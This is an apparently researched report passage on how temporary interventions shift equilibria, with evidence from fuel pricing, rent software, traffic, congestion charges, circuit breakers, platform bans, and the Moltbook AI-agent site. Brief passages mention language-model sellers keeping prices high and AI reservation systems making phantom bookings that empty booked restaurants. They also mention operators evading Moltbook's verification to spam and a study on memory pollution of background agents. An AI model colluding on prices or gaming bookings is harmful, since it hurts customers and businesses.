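The clearest change of equilibrium in a fuel market came from inside the market. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos studied 15 years of prices from every station in Perth, Western Australia. Prices there also moved in cycles, but for years the jumps came at irregular times. A station that raised its price on the wrong day had to keep that price for 24 hours while its rivals sold fuel for less.

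From about 2009, BP, the largest retailer, experimented with raising its prices on Thursdays and then cutting them by two cents a day. Rivals learned to expect this and did the same. The change took about three years, and margins rose as the pattern spread.

BP bore a cost whenever it raised prices and other retailers did not follow, much like the committed group members in the naming experiments of the previous section. Once the other retailers expected a jump on Thursday, raising prices that day became much less risky for everyone. The pattern was still in place when the data ended in 2015, long after the pricing experiments that had created it.

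The pricing rule did not change during this period, and the researchers measured margins relative to wholesale prices, so neither new regulation nor higher oil prices explain the rise. Growing demand or weaker local competition might have raised margins over three years, but would not have made rival companies settle on the same weekday. It is less clear whether the pattern could have survived without BP, which stayed in the market and had a strong incentive to maintain it.

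Perth also suggests that German stations might keep raising prices at noon if Germany abolished the noon rule, because they already expect one another to do so. BP took years to establish a similar expectation about Thursdays in Perth. But German stations can respond to each other within minutes, so any station could gain customers by raising its price a little later than its rivals.

### A settlement about rivals' prices

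In another Australian case, the competition regulator sued Informed Sources in 2014. The company collected station prices and passed them to the big fuel retailers several times an hour, which the regulator argued helped them coordinate. Under a December 2015 settlement, Informed Sources had to offer the public the same data at the same time as the retailers, and the retailer Coles Express agreed to stop using the service.

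Byrne, de Roos and three co-authors later found that competition weakened and margins rose after Coles Express lost access to the data. They argue that a retailer that can't track its rivals' prices closely can't respond quickly to a cut, so its prices become a commitment that rivals can follow upwards. When one of the language-model sellers described earlier could no longer see its rival's prices, the effect was the opposite, because the better-informed rival undercut it.

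Whether unequal information raises or lowers prices therefore depends on how the informed sellers use what they know. The Australian settlement also gave drivers better data, which should have strengthened competition, so its two parts may have worked against each other. The new arrangement stayed in place, so margins might fall again if Coles Express regained the data.

### Rent-setting software in the United States

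American landlords have faced similar accusations over software that recommends rents, most of all software from RealPage, the best-known supplier. According to American Antitrust Institute (2025), the plaintiffs allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy in which competing landlords gave private data to a central program and accepted the rents it recommended. The plaintiffs say this raised rents and left more flats empty.

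The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are:

- RealPage may not use competitors' current private data to recommend rents.
- It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- Its models may not use private data to estimate local differences within a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents.
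- A court-appointed monitor checks that it complies.

Cato Institute (2026) separates two concerns that critics raise about shared pricing tools. The tools may pass private information between competitors, and they may recommend the same price to all of them. The settlement deals mostly with the first concern. Landlords who use the same program can still receive similar recommendations based on public data.

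The rule on old data could also slow any fall in rents. If landlords did coordinate before the settlement, a model trained on the high rents from that period would continue to recommend higher rents after the landlords had stopped sharing current data. This hysteresis would be temporary if newer, lower rents gradually replaced the old ones in the training data.

Some states and cities have gone further than the settlement. In 2024, San Francisco and Philadelphia banned landlords from using software that sets rents using competitors' private data. In 2025, New York became the first state to restrict rent-setting software, with a law aimed at programs that coordinate rents among landlords. These are standing rules, so any fall in rents might last only while they remain in force.

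The available estimates measure the effect of adopting the software. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found in 2024 that buildings using it raised rents faster when demand was strong and lowered them faster when demand was weak, as a landlord with better information would. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimate added about 25 dollars a month to the rent of an affected flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at about 70 dollars a month. Neither estimate shows how much rents would fall if a city banned the software, because landlords who have learned that higher rents are profitable might keep charging them.

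Measuring the effect of a ban is difficult because rents respond slowly. Many leases last a year, and in that time new buildings or a change in local employment can move rents by more than 25 dollars. Rents in San Francisco rose quickly in 2025 as AI companies hired more people, so comparing rents before and after the city's ban would suggest that the ban had raised them. Comparing buildings that had used the software with similar nearby buildings that had not would remove most of the influence of local demand. It could still miss part of the effect, because landlords without the software may also have raised their rents when their competitors did.

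## Field evidence from traffic and commuting

Drivers are learning agents too, but the standard model of route choice has only one equilibrium level of traffic for each road, so an outside intervention has no alternatives to select from. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) prove this in *Transportation Network Analysis* for networks where the travel time on every road depends only on the traffic on that road and rises with it.

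A driver who leaves a slow road makes it slightly faster and the road they join slightly slower, so travel times on the two roads even out however traffic was first divided between them. A temporary toll moves traffic while it is in force, and the old traffic levels return when it ends.

Only the total traffic on each road is unique, though. Suppose 40 drivers pass through two towns, each with two equally good streets, and 20 drivers use each street. The 20 who go left in the first town could all go left in the second, or all go right, and the traffic counts would be the same. A temporary toll could therefore permanently change which drivers take which routes without changing the traffic on any road or anyone's travel time.

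### A junction with two stable patterns

Several equilibria can arise when the delay on one road depends on the traffic on another. In an example adapted from the same textbook, 600 cars choose between two roads. With x₁ hundred cars on road 1 and x₂ hundred on road 2, the travel times in minutes are

road 1: x₁ + 2x₂

road 2: 2x₁ + x₂

If the cars split evenly, both roads take 9 minutes. If all of them take road 1, it takes 6 minutes and road 2 would take 12. If all of them take road 2, these times are reversed. All three patterns are equilibria, but the even split is unstable because a few extra cars on either road make that road the faster one.

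As in the A/B game, a temporary diversion has a lasting effect only if it moves enough drivers. If all 600 cars use road 2, the police would have to divert more than 300 of them to road 1.

Traffic on another road rarely delays drivers more than traffic on their own, but it can where a short road has to give way to a long one. In Boyles and colleagues' second example, 1,800 cars an hour choose between two such roads. The long road always takes 300 seconds. The short one takes 120 seconds when empty, but its drivers have to wait for gaps in the traffic from the long road.

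| Cars per hour on long road | Cars per hour on short road | Time on long road | Time on short road | Stable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,800 | 300 seconds | 182 seconds | Yes |
| 362 | 1,438 | 300 seconds | 300 seconds | No |
| 892 | 908 | 300 seconds | 300 seconds | Yes |

Every driver is better off when nobody uses the long road. But if roadworks on the short road push 400 cars an hour onto the long one, those cars leave too few gaps at the junction for traffic from the short road. When the roadworks end, the short road still takes more than 300 seconds, so more drivers switch to the long road until 892 cars an hour are using it and each driver loses almost two minutes per journey. Closing the long road until drivers had learned that the short one now took 182 seconds would reverse this, and nobody would have a reason to switch back when the long road reopened.

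A navigation app that recommends whichever road is currently faster would not get traffic out of the worse pattern, because both roads take 300 seconds in that pattern. If the app moved about 300 of the 892 cars to the short road, trips there would lengthen to about 340 seconds, and drivers would have good reason to ignore the advice. The short road would become faster only if the app moved more than 530 cars an hour at about the same time.

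Public transport can also have two stable patterns, if more passengers lead to more frequent buses and more frequent buses attract more passengers.

A toll can create several equilibria where there was only one. Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch (2025), in *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls*, study a model in which queues grow and shrink. Without tolls, every equilibrium has the same travel times, and traffic eventually reaches a steady state. With constant tolls, a driver who takes a long, cheap route may queue behind drivers who set out later on a short, expensive one. Different equilibria can then have different costs, and traffic may never reach a steady state. These problems should disappear when the toll ends, because the toll causes them.

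### Two days without much of the Underground

People can also stay on a slow route out of habit or because they don't know a better one. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel card records to see whether commuters went back to their old routes afterwards.

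The researchers followed 18,113 people who had travelled every working morning outside the strike and on at least one strike day. They defined each person's usual journey as the pair of stations that person had used most often before the strike. They then compared the change in disrupted commuters' behaviour with the change in everyone else's, so that anything affecting both groups equally, such as the weather, would cancel out.

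It was harder to tell which commuters the strike had disrupted, because the cards record where people enter and leave the network but not where they change trains. The table gives the results for three definitions of "disrupted". The last column covers only the 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. It shows how many more of the disrupted commuters than of the others were making a different journey on the last working day of the data, a week after the strike.

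| A commuter counts as disrupted if | Extra fall in use of the usual journey | Extra share who had switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They left their usual journey during the strike | 5.7 percentage points | 5.4 percentage points |
| The strike closed their usual entry or exit station | 0.9 percentage points | 2.6 percentage points |
| Their journey time changed by at least 20% | 2.1 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |

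Larcom and colleagues prefer the first definition, because the second misses people whose connecting station closed and the third misses people who found an alternative of similar length. Both errors put some disrupted commuters in the comparison group, which makes the effect look smaller. But the first definition also includes people who changed route during the strike for their own reasons, who may have been more likely to switch anyway. The second definition avoids this problem because commuters had no control over which stations closed. The strike did change some commuters' routes, but their share could well be below the 5% the researchers use in later calculations.

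Disrupted commuters also saved an average of about 20 seconds per journey afterwards, out of 32 minutes, relative to other commuters. This average includes the large majority who went back to their old route.

The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each disrupted commuter's journey, or 18 minutes over two days of commuting in both directions. By saving 40 seconds a day afterward, the average disrupted commuter would recover this time in 27 working days. Larcom and colleagues assume that the savings last four years, and conclude that the strike saved more time than was lost. However, their data cover only six working days after the strike, and their estimate of the lost time leaves out people who did not travel during it.

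The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map is more distorted. The map shows the order of stations but not the true distances between them, so some commuters may not have known how close another station was. There was also some evidence that people on slow lines were more likely to switch. Both findings suggest that the strike worked by giving people information.

Larcom and colleagues also ask whether commuters might have had good reason not to look for a better route. They calculate that trying the best unfamiliar route for one day would be worthwhile unless it cost a commuter more than £380, which seems implausible. In the version published in 2017, they conclude that the cost of searching alone is unlikely to explain why people stayed on slower routes.

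The strike probably did not select a new equilibrium. The commuters who switched routes could have gained by switching alone before the strike, so learning had settled on a pattern that was not an equilibrium. They resemble the simulated sellers who kept their prices high because they had never tried a profitable alternative. The strike would have selected an equilibrium if the new routes had been faster only because many other people were using them too, but only a few percent of commuters switched, which is unlikely to have changed the service that much.

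The strike left more than a third of stations open. If it had closed all of them, commuters could not have discovered better routes within the network. An intervention meant to make people explore therefore has to leave useful alternatives available.

### Lockdowns and working from home

A longer disruption can change what other people offer as well as what each person knows. Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, compared office workers in three Australian states that had long COVID-19 lockdowns with similar workers in less affected states. Through 2023, those who had been locked down worked from home 43% more, or about half a day more per week. More lockdown led to more working from home afterwards, which makes it less likely that another difference between the states was responsible.

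Employers had reduced their office space and advertised more remote and hybrid jobs, while employees had moved away from city centres and equipped their homes for work. These changes reinforce each other, because an employee who lives far from the office is more likely to want a remote job, and a firm with too few desks has reason to offer one. A single worker or firm would have found it harder to shift to remote work alone, so this shift looks more like equilibrium selection than the Underground strike does.

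But Ketter and colleagues can't fully separate this from the effect of costs people had already paid. Someone who has bought a desk and moved house might work from home even if nobody else did. If those costs are the main reason, the difference between the states could shrink as leases end and people change jobs. If firms and workers are mainly responding to each other, it could last much longer.

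### Stockholm turned its charge off and on again

Stockholm provides a rare test of what happens when a city withdraws a road charge. From January to July 2006, drivers paid between 10 and 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. The charge then ended, the city held a referendum in September, and the charge returned permanently in August 2007.

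*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) compares weekday traffic across the boundary with traffic in the same months of 2005. The 2013 figure comes from *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014).

| Period | Charge in force? | Traffic compared with 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2006 | Yes | −28% |
| March to June 2006 | Yes | −21% |
| August 2006 | No | −11% |
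| September 2006 to May 2007 | No | −6% to −11% |
| August to December 2007 | Yes | −19% |
| 2013 | Yes | −22% |

Most of the traffic came back as soon as the charge ended, as the standard model would predict. But from the following September to May, traffic averaged about 8% below its 2005 level, so roughly two fifths of the reduction remained. The exact size of the remaining reduction is uncertain, because roadworks and faulty equipment made the counts less reliable during this period.

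Börjesson and colleagues suggest two explanations. As in the Underground strike, the charge may have pushed some drivers to look for alternatives, which turned out to suit them better than driving. Others may have spent money on an alternative, such as a motorcycle, and had no reason to reverse the decision. Fuel prices changed too little to explain the difference.

Extra public transport can't explain much of the later reduction in traffic on its own. According to EMTA's *Stockholm Congestion Tax Trial* (2007), the city expanded its services by 7% for the trial and kept the extra services until the end of December 2006. If these had been keeping drivers off the road, traffic should have risen in January, but it was 8% to 11% below its 2005 level in the first five months of 2007, compared with 6% to 9% in the last four months of 2006. The extra services may still have helped people get used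 to public transport.

Some drivers who had switched to the train may also have kept taking it because they knew the charge might soon return. In the September referendum, 53% of voters in the city supported the charge. If the city had ruled out bringing it back, more people might have returned to driving.

Part of the reduction in traffic lasted after the charge ended, but the charge's main benefit, shorter delays, seems not to have lasted. During the trial, delays on the main roads into and out of the city fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon. Eliasson reports that congestion in October 2006, without the charge, was about the same as in October 2005.

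The trial's most durable effect was political. The public and the press were mostly hostile before it started, but the share of newspaper articles favoring the charge rose from 3% to 42%. The parties that had opposed the charge later brought it back and eventually agreed to increase it. A temporary measure can therefore have a lasting effect by leading people to make it permanent, even if drivers would return to their old routes without it.

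The effect of the permanent charge has not worn off either. After adjusting for employment, fuel prices and car ownership, Börjesson and colleagues estimate that the charge reduced traffic by 20.9% in 2007 and 22.3% in 2011. Inflation and new tax deductions made the charge cheaper in real terms over this period, so the larger reduction means drivers had become somewhat more sensitive to it.

Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, found that traffic in both Stockholm and Gothenburg responded less strongly to later increases in the charge than to its introduction, possibly because the drivers with the best alternatives had already stopped driving. A city that uses its response to the original charge to predict the effect of an increase may therefore overestimate that effect.

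### New York's charge after twenty months

Since January 2025, New York has charged most drivers $9 to enter the local streets of Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that fewer vehicles were entering the zone after twenty months than in the first year. Metro Magazine's *Q4 Travel Data Reveals Drop in Vehicle Traffic to Manhattan Congestion Zone* (2026) cites regional planning data that also show a decline. Because the charge is still in force, these data can't show what would persist without it.

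The evidence on speed is mixed. SparkyData describes three measures: an indicator based on yellow taxis shows slower traffic, the state's before-and-after figures show faster traffic, and a study using Google Maps estimates that traffic in the zone is faster than it would have been without the charge. These results don't necessarily conflict, since construction or more delivery vans, for example, could slow traffic over time even if the charge keeps it faster than it would otherwise be. Only the Google Maps study is designed to estimate the charge's effect directly.

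Officials and opponents had also worried that drivers would avoid the zone by using highways in other neighbourhoods. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, reports that the city's health department found no increase in air pollution near the main highways outside the zone in the first year. This is some evidence against a large shift of traffic to those roads, but air pollution measures traffic only indirectly, and the department also found little change in air quality inside the zone.

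If New York ended its charge, Stockholm's experience suggests that most of the traffic would return within weeks. A somewhat larger share might stay away than in Stockholm, because New Yorkers have had much longer to change their habits, move house or sell a car. But Stockholm had charged drivers for only seven months before it lifted the charge, so its experience offers little guidance on how much difference the extra time would make.

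### One steady car in a stop-and-go wave

The interventions so far changed which journeys people made. Researchers have also tried to change how traffic flows once people are on the road. On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and further back cars stop completely. This wave of braking can travel backwards through the traffic long after its cause has gone.

In 2018, Raphael Stern and co-authors reported an experiment with more than 20 cars on a circular track. The drivers only had to follow the car ahead, yet waves of braking and accelerating formed without any junction or obstacle. The researchers then controlled one car, keeping its speed steady and close to the traffic's average. It let the gap in front of it grow and shrink instead of changing speed with the wave. The cars behind could then drive steadily too, and the waves died down.

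The waves would probably return if a person took over the controlled car. They formed while people were driving normally, so at that density human drivers can't sustain smooth flow on their own. The controlled car maintains a smooth flow that would otherwise break down, rather than selecting between two stable patterns.

In less dense traffic, a brief intervention might be enough. In many mathematical models of traffic, smooth flow and waves are both stable over a range of densities. At those densities, a controlled car could clear a wave and leave the road, and traffic would stay smooth until someone braked hard enough to start another. This is hysteresis, but the smooth flow would probably not last long on a real road, where hard braking is common.

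In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium ran a much larger trial, putting about 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Team members later reported that human drivers appeared to use less fuel the closer they were behind a controlled car. Proving that the controlled cars caused this is much harder on an open road, because traffic volume changes from minute to minute and drivers can change lanes.

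Researchers could test whether smooth traffic lasts without the controllers by switching them off partway through rush hour on randomly chosen days and monitoring traffic on the same stretch of road. They would have to do this before rush hour began to ease, since waves also disappear when there are fewer cars.

Other drivers may also adapt to the controlled cars. When a controlled car leaves a large gap, other drivers can easily cut in front of it, and each one who does so makes the gap smaller and the control less effective. Human drivers could learn to look for these gaps, just as the car in the earlier two-car example learned to exploit how the driver ahead braked. A trial of only a few days gives them little time to learn this, so its results may overstate how well the method would work in everyday use.

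## Field evidence from trading halts and content moderation

Stock traders have more reason than drivers to adapt to an intervention, and they often know exactly what will trigger it. US exchanges halt all trading if share prices fall past a pre-announced threshold in a day. Each halt is temporary, but the rule is a standing intervention, so traders can respond to it even on days without a halt.

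### Halting a falling market

US exchanges adopted their first circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices fall sharply, in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and their industry advisers, describes the current version. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% threshold applies.

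A trading halt may help if prices are falling because of a run, in which each trader sells because the others are selling. Selling and holding can both be equilibria in that case, and a pause might let traders return to holding. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard tool against such coordination failures. If prices are falling because companies have become less valuable, there is no better equilibrium to return to, and a halt only delays the fall.

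### China's circuit breaker

China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell through the first threshold, then reached the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday it fell through both again, and the market closed half an hour after opening.

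The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the harm had outweighed the benefit, as Lee and Shen (2016) report in *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*.

The two Chinese thresholds were very close together, and the American ones were too on 27 October 1997, when US exchanges halted the market for the first time. The table compares both pairs with the US rule in March 2020, when the pandemic caused four halts in ten days.

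| Market | First halt | Next threshold | Further fall needed after first halt | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.7% | Reached in 24 minutes |
| China, 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | Reached in 7 minutes on the first day |
| US, 2020 | 7% | 13% | 6.5% | Not reached on any of the four days |

If the second US threshold had been 9% in 2020, two points beyond the first as in China, the index would have reached it on three of the four days. Closely spaced thresholds can therefore close a market repeatedly even if they don't make anyone sell faster.

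Other causes also contributed to the Chinese fall. According to the Bank of Finland's institute BOFIT (2016), shares lost 12% that week in Shanghai and 7% in Hong Kong, which had no such rule. Suspending the rule kept the market open but did not end the selling. The CSI 300 rose by 2% the day after the suspension, then fell by about 5% the following Monday.

### Why traders might sell early

Many traders believe that a circuit breaker attracts prices towards its threshold, which they call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain how this could happen without panic. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about what shares are worth. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can reduce their holdings as prices fall and still repay their loans. They can't sell during a halt, so they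 sell before it starts.

At the threshold, the price must fall to what the pessimists will pay. Suppose the optimists value a share at 100, the pessimists value it at 90, and the pessimists own a tenth of all wealth. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly the wealth-weighted average, or 99. With one, the price at the threshold is 90. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the price would drop only from 95 to 90. In a 2017 draft of the study, Chen, Petukhov and Wang find the same pattern in the full model, where a circuit breaker adds more volatility when the pessimists are a small minority.

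The draft also finds that the rule makes very large daily price swings rarer but medium-sized ones more common. A regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the rule will underestimate how often the market will reach it.

### Evidence of a rush

Chen and colleagues tested the model on trades from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index. Vereckey summarises the results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached a threshold, trading increased, prices became more volatile, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose most steeply near the threshold. This fits the model, but a market close to the threshold has just fallen by almost 7%, and such markets are volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

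Comparing shares with and without the rule would deal with this problem. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) describes such a comparison by Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak, which was possible because US regulators introduced halts for individual shares in stages. Shares covered by the rule had fewer and smaller extreme price movements. Well-informed traders held back some of their orders as a halt approached, because a halt would have stopped them from trading on what they knew.

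Anticipation can therefore slow a fall as well as speed it up. The difference may arise because owners of a share that stops trading for five minutes can still reduce their risk by selling other shares, but a market-wide halt leaves them no such option. Studies of individual Asian markets are mixed too. Guillaumie and colleagues cite one from Taiwan in which prices accelerated mainly towards the upper limit, and one from India in which trading accelerated only towards the lower limit.

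The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then recovered, and after each of the four halts it stopped falling before it reached 13%, in some cases only slightly before. But this is a weak test, because the index fell by at least 6% on only five days and went on to reach 7% on four of them. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so selling had little time to build gradually.

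### Whether halts calm markets

Guillaumie and colleagues studied 8,896 halts in individual shares and funds on European exchanges between April and December 2016. About half were suitable for their main analysis. Share prices fluctuated less in the ten minutes after a halt than in the ten minutes before, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

The results were better on 24 June, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union. Where several halts followed one another within minutes, volatility fell much more and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 0.6 percentage points. But exchanges halt trading when volatility is unusually high, and it tends to fall after such moments anyway. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what would have happened without the halts.

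The apparent effect of the March 2020 trading halts depends on how soon afterward researchers look. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds more volatility and wider price gaps immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. The MWCB Working Group found that prices soon became steadier. In Vereckey's article, Chen sees no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning before the halts and thinks it would probably have managed without them.

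### Halts when programs do the trading

Computer programs place most orders in large stock markets, and they can react to a pause much faster than people can. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a few minutes, just short of the 10% drop needed to trigger a market-wide halt under the rules at the time. A separate safeguard stopped trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and the market rebounded within minutes.

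A five-second pause may have been enough to end a run among trading programs, and prices recovered without a further pause. If so, this is a rare example of a very brief stop with a lasting effect. But it is only one case, and prices might have rebounded anyway. The pause also applied only to futures, and some individual shares traded for as little as one cent that afternoon.

Fast trading makes coordination between exchanges harder. In March 2020, the main futures exchange learned of each halt through a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, by which time about 4,400 contracts had been traded. Reopening also depends on a few firms. The five most active firms accounted for a larger share of trading at the reopening after a halt than at a normal opening, so a fault in their programs could delay a recovery.

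Market participants seem to have learned from the halts. Shares resumed trading fastest after the fourth halt, and the MWCB Working Group attributes this partly to practice.

Simulations could test such cases more systematically. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market in which mistaken orders push prices down and some agents sell automatically to limit their losses. Halting trade was about as effective as rejecting orders below a minimum price when both rules used the same price range and time window. According to the study, real prices often fall for other reasons.

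### Reddit's bans in 2015

Online platforms can also stop a pattern of behaviour immediately, but their users may resume it elsewhere. In 2015, the discussion site Reddit banned several communities for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, which was racist.

Eshwar Chandrasekharan and co-authors studied the ban's effects in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), using more than 100 million posts and comments. They matched members of the two banned communities with users who had similar accounts and posted in similar parts of Reddit, but not in those two, and compared how the groups changed after the ban. To measure hate speech, they compiled lists of words characteristic of the banned communities.

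More members of the banned communities stopped using Reddit than the comparison suggested would have stopped without the ban. Those who stayed reduced their use of the listed words by at least 80%. Many moved to other communities on the site, but hate speech there did not increase significantly. Perhaps too few newcomers joined any one community to change its norms, like the committed minorities that were too small to change a group's chosen name in the experiments described earlier.

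Users who replaced the listed words with new insults would also appear to have improved, so the true reduction may be smaller. Because the communities stayed banned, the study can't show whether their members would have returned to their old behaviour if Reddit had lifted the bans.

### Communities that moved elsewhere

The study also had no data on what people did after they left Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and co-authors, followed two communities that moved to their own websites. They were r/The_Donald, whose members supported Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who blamed women for their lack of relationships.

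After they moved, both communities became smaller and less active, and attracted fewer newcomers. But signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among users from r/The_Donald. This could have happened because the most committed members were the most likely to move, or because members changed once they had less contact with other people. A platform that measured only its own content would have missed this increase.

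In a later study, Horta Ribeiro and co-authors (2023) examined the temporary shutdown of Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. Parler went offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, after Amazon stopped hosting it. Using records of what people did on their computers and phones, the researchers found that the shutdown raised the probability that an active Parler user visited another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Total activity on fringe networks, including Parler, did not fall.

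Parler never regained its earlier popularity. A social network is more useful to each user when others use it too, so people who had moved together to a rival had little reason to return alone. The shutdown may have changed which network people used without changing how much they used social networks overall. But Apple and Google kept Parler out of their app stores for longer than the shutdown lasted, which also made recovery harder.

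### Twitter's removals after 6 January

The day after Parler's shutdown began, Twitter announced that it had removed more than 70,000 accounts in response to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Stefan McCabe and co-authors (2024) studied the effect using a panel of more than 500,000 active Twitter users. Less misinformation circulated afterwards, both from the removed accounts and from people who had followed them. Many other users who had spread misinformation left Twitter voluntarily.

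The fall among followers suggests that removing some accounts can change the behaviour of those that remain, because they no longer have the same material to share. But the attack also changed what people posted, and the study could not separate its effect from that of the removals. The study covers only Twitter, and some of the misinformation may have moved to other platforms.

From late 2022, Twitter restored many suspended accounts under its new owner, Elon Musk. This could have shown whether the old behaviour would return once the suspensions ended, but Musk also cut the company's moderation staff and changed its rules.

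### Platforms whose users are AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 active agents by 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that.

Agents on Moltbook download a checklist of instructions from the site every 30 minutes, so its operators can quickly change what thousands of agents do. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined six changes to these instructions over 40 days. Limits on how often agents could post and filters on content changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

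The agents themselves barely moderated content. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and harmful posts stayed up. The agents also kept little memory between sessions, so if the operators removed a rule, most agents would probably stop following it at their next update.

A security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours in early February offers some evidence on whether an interruption has lasting effects. Afterwards, every agent's owner had to log it in again. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts before the breach to 0.06% after it, while posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Li attributes the decline to human owners who had been prompting their agents to write such posts and now had to reconnect them. This explanation is less convincing because Li also reports that agents under close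 human control returned first. About two thirds of the agents in the data first posted after the initial period, so the change may reflect new agents rather than a lasting effect on existing ones.

Li also found that four accounts had written about a third of all comments, and that their share later fell to 0.5%. In the abstract, Li attributes this drop to the platform's intervention. But almost all of these comments appeared on a single day, so whoever ran the accounts may have stopped on their own. Other accounts soon began posting thousands of comments.

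Simulations allow controlled tests. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a simulated network of language-model users who could post, share and follow one another. They tested six changes to the platform's design and found only modest improvements. Showing posts in chronological order, for example, spread attention more evenly but gave extreme views more prominence. The simulation did not include bans, and its users had no other platform to join.

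### Anticipation and displacement

An exchange can make its halts harder to anticipate by keeping the threshold secret. About half of the European exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues surveyed do this. An exchange could also halt trading at random or base halts on something other than the price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, finds that basing halts on volatility weakens the magnet effect. But traders may be less willing to place orders if they don't know when a halt will come or how long it will last. Guillaumie and colleagues find no clear evidence on whether secrecy does more good than harm.

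When an online platform warns a community before banning it, users have a chance to change their behaviour, but the community also has time to organise a move elsewhere. Reddit put r/The_Donald behind a warning page in June 2019, a year before banning it, and its members had set up a replacement website by the time the ban came.

Whether people move to another exchange or platform depends on how well it works without the original. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models a circuit breaker that halts a main exchange and a smaller one together. In the model, traders switch from the main exchange to the smaller one, where prices become more volatile. Guillaumie and colleagues studied cases where the main exchange halted trading in a share but smaller exchanges stayed open. Trading on the smaller exchanges almost stopped because traders waited for the main exchange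 to set a new price. Parler's users, by contrast, could immediately find similar content and company on other networks.

Operators of AI agents could easily move their agents to another platform, and *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists several. An operator might also be able to stay and use another agent on the same site. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people also got around the site's verification system to run spam campaigns. Banning one agent therefore does little to stop its operator, and a study that follows only the banned accounts would overestimate the ban's effect. Researchers would need to follow operators across accounts and platforms, as the Parler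 study followed people across networks.

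## Proposals for governing populations of AI agents

An exchange that halts trading at least knows that it is intervening. A company that releases an AI system may not, although people and other programs will adapt to the system. Trivedi and colleagues therefore define a measure of the harm a release can do, which they call equilibrium selection risk:

equilibrium selection risk = W(old equilibrium) − W(new equilibrium)

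W measures a society's welfare at an equilibrium, for example as the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent. The risk of a release is the welfare lost if it moves society into another basin. In the A/B game, a release that tips the population from all-A to all-B has a risk of 1 per agent, because each agent's payoff falls from 4 to 3. Despite its name, the measure doesn't include the probability of the shift, which a regulator would also need to know.

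Trivedi and colleagues give an example set in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' programs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs treat the bookings as real demand. Tables stay empty in fully booked restaurants, although every system does what its designers asked. However, this may not be a shift between equilibria. If phantom bookings help a user whatever the rival systems do, empty tables are the only equilibrium while the systems operate, and the problem should end once they are shut down.

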